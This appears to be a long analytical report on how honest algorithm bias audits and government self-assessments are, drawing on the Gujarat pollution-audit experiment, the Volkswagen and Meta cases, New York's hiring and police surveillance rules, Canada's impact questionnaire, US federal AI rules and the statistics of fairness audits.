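- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They had engineers from independent colleges recheck a random 20% of the readings. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

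The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare those measurements with what auditors had reported.

Under the old system, the reports were largely false. Auditors reported that particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the result for all the pollutants combined, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

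| | Readings within the limit, per engineers | Readings within the limit, per auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays its auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Auditor assigned, centrally paid and rechecked | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The gap, which measures false passes, shrank by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. These firms evidently knew how to audit honestly, and did so more often when the plant no longer paid them and someone might check their work.

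Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

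The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which hints that pay mattered, but no comparison group of plants got the other changes without the bonuses.

### What carries over to software

Gujarat's regulator already certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. It barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could strike off anyone who filed a false report. The auditors still made up readings. A bias-audit law that relies on qualifications, rotation and the threat of being struck off would repeat an arrangement that failed there.

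Copying the experimental system would be harder, because a bias audit often has no single right answer to recheck. The parcel company described earlier could report an impact ratio of 0.6 for warehouse jobs or 0.8 for all jobs pooled, and a second auditor would confirm whichever figure the company chose. Rechecks would catch an auditor who invented a selection rate, but they would not have caused problems for HireVue, because its auditor accurately stated the report's limits.

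Another difference is that the engineers in Gujarat could put their own instruments in the chimney, whereas anyone rechecking a hiring tool needs applicants' records held by the company or its vendor. If those records are accurate and complete, the tool is easier to recheck than chimney emissions, because the same data will produce the same ratio a year later. But if somebody has doctored them, the second auditor will get the same wrong ratio as the first.

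Even honest bias audits would not necessarily change how companies behave. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so a truthful bad report could be very expensive for a plant. In New York, by contrast, a bad impact ratio does not violate the audit law.

The new system in Gujarat also did not reduce avoidance. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming the rule did not apply to them, and the rate was about the same in both groups. New York employers gave Consumer Reports the same explanation. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other industries or countries.

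### Deceiving an honest tester

The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The auditor would then have accurately reported pollution levels that were lower than usual. Duflo and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, but Volkswagen deliberately did much the same thing on a far larger scale.

For about a decade, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that ran cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency served a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. Volkswagen first responded that it was cooperating with the investigation and could not comment further, as quoted in the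 Cars.com article *EPA Volkswagen Violated the Clean Air Act with Diesels*.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars involved at about 590,000. The department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* lists three felony counts, including obstruction of justice. The case shows that a large company with a valuable name will deceive a government tester if enough money depends on the result.

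The evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is more recent and more disputed. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about Meta's ad library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024 regulators in Japan were searching the library to see how well Meta kept out scams, and Meta feared that they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to the documents, staff worked out what the regulators were likely to search for and removed the scam advertisements that those searches turned up. One stated aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta went on to use the approach in other countries.

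Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements was not misleading. He said that the company deleted them from its platforms as well as from the library, so a cleaner library meant fewer scams. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone has a point, because people in Japan were spared the advertisements that Meta deleted. But the regulators were using a few searches as a sample of everything on the platforms, and once Meta cleaned up those particular searches, the sample no longer represented the rest. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called it "regulatory theater". Volkswagen admitted its deception in court, while Meta denies that it misled anyone.

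Neither case was a bias audit. The researchers who studied New York's audits described withheld reports and worthless test data, but no proven case of a company giving its auditor a doctored tool. This is weak reassurance, because catching such cheating requires someone to compare the system under test with the one in use. An auditor who works from the client's documents, as ORCAA did, or from a spreadsheet the client prepared, cannot make that comparison.

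### The market for audits

For their 2022 survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did algorithmic audits or closely related work. Of the 152 who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Among outside auditors hired by a client, 58% said they lacked necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, while none of the in-house auditors said this. Only 16 respondents were hired auditors, so the 58% is rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

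Auditors had hardly any common rules. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the client never made.

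Respondents disagreed about what to do, though nearly all wanted compulsory audits. They ranked the accreditation of auditors near the bottom of a list of 13 possible measures, and the experience of certified auditors in Gujarat suggests the respondents were right to expect little from it. Every auditor whom several respondents named among the best had made at least one audit public. The one named most often was Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA. ORCAA did the HireVue audit, which ended up as advertising even though it came from one of the most respected people in the business.

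The survey is four years old and its respondents were mostly American. Since then the European Union has created a much bigger market for audits. Its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes the largest online platforms and search engines assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, and pay for independent audits. An auditor might have to consider illegal content, elections and public health as well as discrimination in the same engagement, and the law leaves a good deal of freedom over method.

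Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the rules, companies' submissions to official consultations, and the services auditing firms advertise. They expected traditional auditing firms to shape the work, and warned that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could displace the more searching methods academics have developed. Their warning is a forecast based on the law and the market, so it can't show that any particular platform's audit was weak.

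The European law has one protection that New York's lacks. Independent researchers can apply for official approval to study a platform's risks, and the platform then has to give them data or an effective alternative. If this works, a paid auditor's report will no longer be the only account of what happens inside the company, and an auditor who overlooks an obvious problem may be embarrassed when a researcher finds it.

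### What auditors say in their defence

Some auditors turn down work to protect their independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits when the client demanded to review them before publication. O'Neil said she most often lost jobs because a lawyer was nervous. If ORCAA found a problem that the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer claim ignorance. Lawyers would not worry about this if they expected the auditor to approve everything. But their caution also means that the companies with the most to hide seldom commission audits, so voluntary audits probably come from companies that expect to do well.

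ORCAA instead argued in its report that HireVue had no obligation to hire an auditor, that most companies never do, and that documented software is easier to examine than a recruiter's private judgement. Those points are true, but ORCAA also wrote that the audit was to HireVue's credit and was evidence that the company cares about fairness, which is an odd thing for an auditor to certify about a paying client.

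Other auditors have tried to write their independence into the contract. When researchers from Northeastern University audited the hiring-software company pymetrics, the company paid them through a grant before the results were in. The researchers didn't tell the company what they would examine, and they kept the right to publish. They examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients. Brookings considered this audit much more thorough than HireVue's. Even so, many academics in the field signed an open letter objecting when pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

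The best evidence in defence of paid auditors is that they sometimes publish damaging findings about their clients. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, reported in 2020 that some of the company's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Goodman and Tréhu harshly criticised the audit but accepted that the auditors had been independent.

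More than half of the audits published in New York contained an impact ratio below 0.8, whereas auditors in Gujarat had passed almost every plant on smoke. This suggests that New York's auditors are not simply inventing good results. They have also had less reason to, because a bad result does their clients much less harm.

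## Do public agencies assess their own systems honestly?

A public agency often writes its own assessment, so it doesn't need to find a lenient auditor. Many rules also let the agency rate how risky its system is, and that rating determines which safeguards it has to adopt. Police and security bodies can claim exemptions that no employer gets. Although an agency has nothing to sell, it may have already chosen and paid for the system before assessing it, which gives it a reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

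Public agencies are easier to check than companies in one respect, because inspectors general and state auditors can demand an agency's documents, and they publish their findings. Some agencies also act on unfavorable findings about their own systems, as Amsterdam did when it dropped a welfare-fraud model after its own pilot showed bias.

### The New York police and their surveillance tools

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed by the City Council in 2020, requires the New York Police Department to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Each policy must cover ten topics, including what the technology can do, who outside the department can see the data, and any disparate impact on groups protected by the city's human rights law. The police must publish a draft at least 90 days before they start using a new tool, and the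 public then has 45 days to comment. Nobody outside the department can veto the tool. The Department of Investigation's Inspector General for the police audits each year whether officers follow the policies.

The police published 36 draft policies in January 2021, on time. The Inspector General's office reviewed the final versions and concluded in *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2022) that the police had "largely complied". But the policies were so general that the office could not carry out the audit the Act required. The section on rules for using the tool had essentially the same wording in 83% of them. In 33 of the 36, the police wrote that they knew of no health and safety issues, and they told the office they had done no new research to look for any.

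The sections on discrimination had the least content, partly because of how the Act was drafted. The Act refers to disparate impacts "of the surveillance technology impact and use policy", and the police took this literally, assessing the document instead of the technology. A policy that forbids biased policing will always pass that test. Only five of the 36 policies discussed whether the technology might affect some groups more than others. All 36 included a promise that safeguards would "mitigate the risk of impartial and biased law enforcement", where "impartial" was presumably meant to be "partial".

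The police also covered several tools with a single policy. They put Digidog, a four-legged robot that carries cameras and microphones, under the policy for "situational awareness cameras", which gave the public no information about a walking camera. They said they grouped tools because the deadline was tight, the tools worked in similar ways, and officers would have fewer repetitive policies to memorise. They also argued that the Act did not require an inventory of every tool.

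The Inspector General's office disagreed, pointing out that the Act refers to "a surveillance technology" in the singular. Its stronger objection was practical, that if the police can add a new robot to an old camera policy, they can start using it at once and skip the 90 days' notice. The office tried to check whether the grouped tools were alike, but the list the police supplied did not describe what each tool could do, and it also grouped some of them. In a written assessment, grouping hides a tool that would cause concern inside a larger category, much as pooling warehouse and office jobs can hide a disparity in an impact ratio.

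In 2023 the police introduced five more tools without writing a new policy for any of them. One was Digidog, which they had piloted earlier. The Inspector General's office accepted that four of the five were enhancements that needed only an addendum to an existing policy, but it found the addenda incomplete. City & State (2024) reported that the office now accepted grouping "substantially similar" tools but still considered Digidog's placement "overly expansive". According to amNewYork, a December 2024 review of police drones found that the published policy had not fully disclosed what the drones could do, including mapping and breaking glass.

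The council then rewrote the law through Local Law 56 of 2025, which requires a policy for every new and distinct technology. In February 2026 the police revised all their policies. As a result, the Inspector General's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) moved several recommendations from "rejected" to "implemented", including the one for separate policies. Digidog now comes under "Remote Controlled Robots: Tactical". The police still reject a working group that would have included council members and advocacy groups.

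The new policies at least address the right question, which is whether the technology itself has a disparate impact. In *Facial Recognition* (2026), the police department writes that it does not believe the technology has shown "any potentially disparate impacts". It acknowledges studies that found lower accuracy for some groups, but answers that the software has improved greatly in tests by the standards institute NIST, that several people review each possible match, and that a match alone never justifies an arrest.

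Those are relevant points, but the section gives no error rates from the department's own searches. It also treats discrimination only as a matter of accuracy. The software compares a suspect's face with photos of people the police have arrested or who have been on parole. A group that the police arrest more often therefore has more faces that could be falsely matched, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Inspector General's office counts its recommendation on disparate impact as implemented because the police have now written about the subject, though they did not have to measure anything.

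### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments score their own automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production, and to update the assessment when the system changes.

The assessment is a questionnaire. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about the steps the department has taken to reduce it. The Government of Canada's current page on the tool lists what the department must consider, such as effects on people's rights, health and income, how long those effects last, whether they are reversible, and how well the system performs for clients of different identities.

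Each answer earns points, and the department's risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system in one of four levels. The level then sets the duties:

| Level | Risk score | Peer review | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software alone |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The software alone |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person |

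If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. Suppose a system that decides on work permits has a risk score of 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, the score falls to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, or Level II, where the software can decide alone. The department's own answers determine both the risk score and the mitigation points. So a department that wants to take its caseworkers out of the process has a reason to overstate its safeguards, although this is no evidence that any department has done so.

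Peer review is the main protection against departments scoring their own systems too leniently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide (2025) describes experts checking the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness and ethical problems. But the department's own score determines whether a system needs peer review, so a system wrongly scored at Level I avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

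There is little evidence on how many of the government's systems the assessments cover. The directive does not apply to national security systems, and its 2021 text covered only systems that a department developed or bought after April 1, 2020. According to the OECD, the government compiled an early version of a public AI register from published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. The assessments evidently did not list every system departments were using. Some of the missing systems may have needed no assessment, because they were too old or made no decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show how often departments broke the rules.

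Evidence on accuracy is even harder to find. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the Canadian process, pointed out that it relies on self-assessment. This criticism of the design doesn't show how often departments get their scores wrong. To find out, someone would have to rescore a random sample of systems from the underlying documents and compare the results, much as the engineers in Gujarat remeasured the chimneys. In a consultation paper for the Secretariat's third review of the directive, the government itself lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

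### US federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

American federal agencies have no equivalent score. They decide whether each use of AI belongs in a single category that carries extra duties. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules in memoranda. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2024 memorandum, under President Biden, required risk assessments and safeguards for uses that affected people's rights or safety, and included a process for waivers. The 2025 memorandum, under President Trump, replaced it and kept much of it, but merged rights and safety risks into one category, "high-impact" AI.

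A use of AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted by the law firm Akin. For each such use, the agency must test the system before deploying it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system for adverse impacts and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements for existing high-impact uses or end those uses.

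The words "principal basis" leave the same kind of gap as "substantially assist" did in New York's hiring law. When software flags benefit claims as suspicious and a caseworker decides them, the agency can conclude that the caseworker's judgement is the principal basis, even if the caseworker agrees with nearly every flag. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told the government technology news site FedScoop that the phrase might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

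The government's inventory suggests that agencies use the phrase "principal basis" to take systems out of the high-impact category. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses and labelled roughly 430 of them (12%) high-impact, compared with a comparable share of about 16% in 2024. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new class for those presumed to be high-impact but found not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The fall in the high-impact share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definition changed and NASA alone added about 400 entries, mostly research projects.

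More labels changed around the April deadline. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards.
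- The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one.
- The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security had posted no update.

The details make the relabelling look less suspicious. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency's was a system for managing records. An agency could reasonably decide that none of these was the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Homeland Security's silence is more worrying, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces, and the public had no updated account of the safeguards. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as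 an excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

Agencies can also ask their own chief AI officer for a waiver if a safeguard would seriously obstruct critical work. The National Law Review notes that the National Archives allows this only in "exceptional circumstances". FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. One was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived an independent review of a document-search tool that it did not class as high-impact. There might be few waivers because agencies are complying, or because an agency can avoid every safeguard at once, with less to explain, by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The published inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so outsiders can't check either explanation there.

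### The Comptroller returns to New York City

New York City does not apply its hiring law's methods to its own agencies. A separate law, Local Law 35 of 2022, requires them to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counted 86 tools at 19 agencies in the report for 2025, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022.

The State Comptroller has twice examined how the city governs these tools. In the first audit, published in 2023, the Comptroller reviewed the police and the agencies for education, buildings and children's services, and called the city's approach "incomplete and ad hoc". City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that a new central technology office would improve coordination, as City & State (2023) reported.

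In a follow-up on August 27, 2026, the Comptroller found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. The technology office still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for public concerns. Some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools.

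The technology office said it was reviewing the findings and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report. That number could have risen because agencies use more AI or because they report more of it, and in either case it doesn't show how many tools are still unreported. In October 2025, the office wrote in the *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) that it expected to publish new policy documents "imminently". According to the Comptroller's follow-up, much of the basic work was still unfinished in April 2026.

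The council has ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate these tools and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said that summer that the budget included six positions for it, but by September City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### How much of this is bad faith

The best evidence of bad faith concerns the police, mostly their use of facial recognition. Their draft policy said the software did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, which was false in the ordinary sense of those terms. When commenters objected that the terms had no standard definition, the police deleted the sentence instead of explaining what the software did.

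The final version cited "an important federal government study" to suggest that human reviewers could correct racial errors in the software, but did not name it. The Inspector General's office obtained the study and found that NIST had described human performance as "beyond the scope" of the work. The police answered that NIST had mentioned systems combining software and human reviewers. That was true, but NIST had left the question of how well they work to future research. Somebody may have misread the study, but the police still reassured the public with a finding it did not contain.

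A third example is more ambiguous. The police wrote in their policy that their social media software could reach only public information or whatever users' privacy settings allowed. The Inspector General's office called this accurate, but noted that officers also create fake accounts and get people to accept them as contacts, which lets the officers see posts that strangers can't. The police had disclosed this practice elsewhere, but not in the policy.

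Vague rules can explain much of the rest. The police had resisted writing separate policies for years, but they wrote them within a year after the council made the requirement explicit. This suggests that the loose wording of the 2020 Act mattered a great deal. The wording doesn't entirely excuse the police, because the Act didn't stop them from assessing the technology itself, and they had done so for five tools.

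Staffing is a problem for oversight offices as well as the agencies they check. The Inspector General for the NYPD left in December 2025, and the post was still vacant the following May. The Department of Investigation said it had to wait for a new commissioner to make the appointment, according to Sussman (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*. Even if the office filled its open positions, it would have about one investigator for every 2,400 police officers, the local news site Hoodline (2026) estimates. An office that small can read the policies, but it will struggle to find out whether officers follow them. Stricter rules don't remove that problem, since some police forces kept using facial recognition after their cities banned it.

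### Why let agencies assess themselves at all?

An agency's staff know what a system is for, and a questionnaire they must complete before launch makes them consider who it could hurt while they can still change the design. An outside auditor who arrives a year later can only recommend changes to a system the agency already depends on. The federal deadline seems to have led a few agencies to reconsider their systems like this. Veterans Affairs pulled back four uses, and Labor said it had stopped any that fell short, although outsiders can't tell whether those systems were harmful or merely had incomplete paperwork.

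A written assessment also gives outsiders something to contest. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand the software used in decisions about his clients, such as whether they can work or must separate from their spouses. In New York, the Inspector General's office could catch the police's false account of the NIST study because the police had put their reassurance about facial recognition in writing, which the Act did not require.

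This benefit depends on how specific the document is, since nobody can disprove a general promise to be impartial. Seattle's police wrote 353 pages about their licence-plate readers, including how often they used them, who decided where to deploy them and which outside bodies could see the data. New York's policy on the same technology ran to about ten pages. Both departments described their own equipment, but Seattle's report had to go through public review and then to the city council, while New York's draft had to satisfy only three police lawyers.

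## What can an auditor prove about a system its owner controls?

An auditor who can test a system gets results as well as written promises, and statisticians can work out how much those results prove. Even when the owner is honest, a test needs several hundred people in each group to detect a moderate bias reliably. If the owner might change the system after the audit, or might answer the auditor differently from everyone else, the auditor usually needs evidence the owner doesn't control.

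### How many people an honest test needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run. An auditor sees only a sample of applicants, and chance will make the gap in that sample larger or smaller than ten points. Chance can also make a fair tool look biased, and tests conventionally limit the probability of that error to 5% (the significance level). The auditor might also miss a real bias. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing one biased tool in five.

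Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. For two groups of equal size with true selection rates p and q, it comes to:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the selection rates vary by chance. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384.2, so the auditor needs 385 people in each group. With a hundred men and a hundred women, as in the example at the start of this report, the power would be about 30%.

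| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.6 | 90 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | 1,560 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 3,200 |

Halving the gap between the two selection rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The last row has the same impact ratio as the second but requires a sample about eight times as large, because its two rates are only two points apart. This is a problem for hiring audits, since many employers interview only one applicant in ten.

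Differences in selection rates are even harder to detect for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants, the smallest share that New York's rules don't let the auditor leave out, and the tool selects 40% of its members and 50% of everyone else. Because the comparison group is so large, about 190 members of the small group would give the test 80% power, but the employer would need about 9,600 applicants to have that many.

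If a group is too small, no audit result can be convincing. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the tool rejects every one of them. All 35 would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). Combined groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity, are the most likely to be too small.

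An auditor who insists on statistical significance will protect the smallest groups least, while one who ignores it will flag many fair tools as biased. Ferrara and colleagues recommend reporting the range of gaps consistent with the data, using a method that still works for small groups. This stops readers from taking a result based on a tiny sample as evidence that a tool is fair, though it can't make up for missing data.

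Tests of error rates usually need even more people. To measure how often a medical model misses sick patients, for instance, an auditor can use only the patients who were sick. In one example from Singh and colleagues, comparing rates of correctly identified cases took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a five-point gap in its error measure takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

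A finding of "no significant difference" can thus mean that the tool is fair or that the auditor tested too few people. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) warns researchers in education not to treat a small measured gap as proof of no bias without first checking statistical power. In the usual test, the auditor presumes that the tool is fair until the data show otherwise, which favors a company with little data. Singh and colleagues note that an auditor can reverse this presumption. The company would then have to show that any gap is below some tolerated level, and a small sample would make that harder.

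Apart from sampling error, results close to a pass mark can also change when an unchanged model runs under different numerical settings. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), six of 60 pass-fail verdicts changed this way, all of them among the 17 whose sampling uncertainty included the pass mark. An auditor who reports that uncertainty with each verdict therefore warns readers about the fragile cases.

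### Repeating a test until the tool passes

These calculations assume that the auditor runs one test and reports it. Suppose an unfair tool has a 30% chance of passing any one test by luck. The chance that it fails five independent tests in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so it has an 83% chance of passing at least one. If the company publishes only that one, readers see a genuine result from a proper test and have no way of knowing about the other four. (Tests that reuse much of the same data aren't independent, and for those the figure would usually be lower.)

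*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for searching through many models and picking one because it looks fair on a particular sample. Gerchick and colleagues used the same term for steering in New York's audits. A conscientious engineer can do this unintentionally, since if they try a dozen versions and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, that gap is small partly by chance.

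To show how much the choice of training and test data can change a fairness result, researchers trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men and women. They trained and tested the models on ten random divisions of the data. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20%, about twice that of the others. But on its best division, its gap was only 6.7%, and it was the fairest of the four. On a set of German credit records, its gap averaged 9.2% but was 0.8% on the best division.

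The choice of location also affects the result. Black and colleagues trained and tested a logistic regression model on mortgages in the county that contains Boston and found a gap of 8.7%. The same model had a gap of 30.6% in a more rural part of greater Boston. A lender could test honestly in the city and still not know how the model treats applicants elsewhere.

To make audits harder to game, companies could record every analysis they run, including those they don't use, and commit to a testing plan in advance. A regulator could also run the test itself, on a set of hypothetical applicants that the company hasn't seen. It would have to replace even a confidential test set regularly, because companies that take the same test repeatedly will drift towards models that happen to suit it. Committing to a plan in advance is also less useful when a company already holds the data, because it may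 know how a test will turn out before committing to it.

Black and colleagues also make a legal argument for these burdens. Courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance or to how they measured it, so a company that claims its model is fair should have to meet a comparable standard. I find this persuasive for published claims of fairness, since only the company knows how many tests it ran.

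### Changing the system after the audit

Recording every test doesn't help if the company later replaces the system. Computer scientists have studied this problem using the demographic parity gap, which is one group's selection rate minus the other's. In the hiring example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The gap can look mild when the impact ratio looks severe. For example, rates of 15% and 5% also differ by 0.1, but their ratio is 0.33.

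In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an auditor who sends applications to a company's model and records the decisions. The company answers truthfully but can later switch to another model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the applications the auditor has already tried, because the auditor could send them again. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate of the gap between groups would stay correct, within a chosen margin, for every model the company is allowed to switch to.

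An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Suppose a tool would select half of the 2,000 women it will assess. An auditor checks its decisions on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and correctly estimates the selection rate at about 50%. If the company can still change the other 1,000 decisions, it can lower the women's selection rate to about 25% or raise it to about 75% without contradicting any answer the auditor recorded.

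How freely an owner can change a model after an audit without being caught depends on the kind of model. If the auditor knows that a tool interviews everyone with more than a certain number of years' experience, and it rejects an applicant with five years and accepts one with six, those two answers reveal its decision for every other applicant. The owner could not hide any later change. At the other extreme, a model can be flexible enough to give any answer to any applicant, regardless of its answers for the rest. Each answer then reveals only one decision.

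Yan and Zhang found the best possible way to choose the questions, but it takes too much computation to use, so they also designed a more practical method. Both methods require the auditor to know what type of model the company uses. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, point out that an auditor can rely on a company's declaration of its model type only as far as they can verify it, for example through legal powers to get data from the company's servers.

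For very flexible models, clever questions don't help at all. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of decisions, no black-box strategy gives better protection against a later change than random sampling. The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After the audit, the range still open to the company is:

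2 − (share of one group audited + share of the other group audited)

If the auditor checks 20% of each group, the remaining range is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, whichever people the auditor picks. Godinot and colleagues proved a similar result for models that can fit any pattern on a limited number of people while staying accurate on the rest. This is closer to how large modern models behave.

Random sampling still gives a good estimate of the system the auditor was shown. The theorem concerns only what the auditor can guarantee about the system after the audit.

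Their experiments suggest that the type of model matters in practice. They audited 10% of each of three datasets and calculated how much the company could still change the gap. On the two larger datasets, which covered income and reoffending, the company could change it very little with simple models. With the most flexible models, it could move the gap across almost the full range of 2 on the income data, though much less on the reoffending data. Even simple models were harder to audit on the third dataset, which covered only 395 students. A regulator could reasonably ask more of a company that uses a complicated model where a simple one would do.

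Companies can fairly object to very thorough questioning, because an auditor who can predict all of a model's decisions has in effect copied it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor designed to learn how a model's treatment of one group compares with its treatment of another, without reconstructing the model. In the paper's experiments, the auditor could estimate this gap accurately while the answers it had collected still fitted several different models.

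### How much 400 checks can rule out

In August 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a company could do after an audit of a given size. They assume a fixed list of people in two groups and a company that wants to favour one of them. After the audit, the company can always widen the gap by at least:

(N − B) / s_max

- N is the number of decisions the company would want to reverse. It counts everyone in the favoured group whom the audited system rejects and everyone in the other group whom it selects.
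- B is the audit budget, meaning the number of people whose decisions the auditor can check. The company can't change those without being caught.
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

If B is larger than N, the bound is zero. When the groups are the same size, the bound is exact, meaning the company can reach it but not exceed it.

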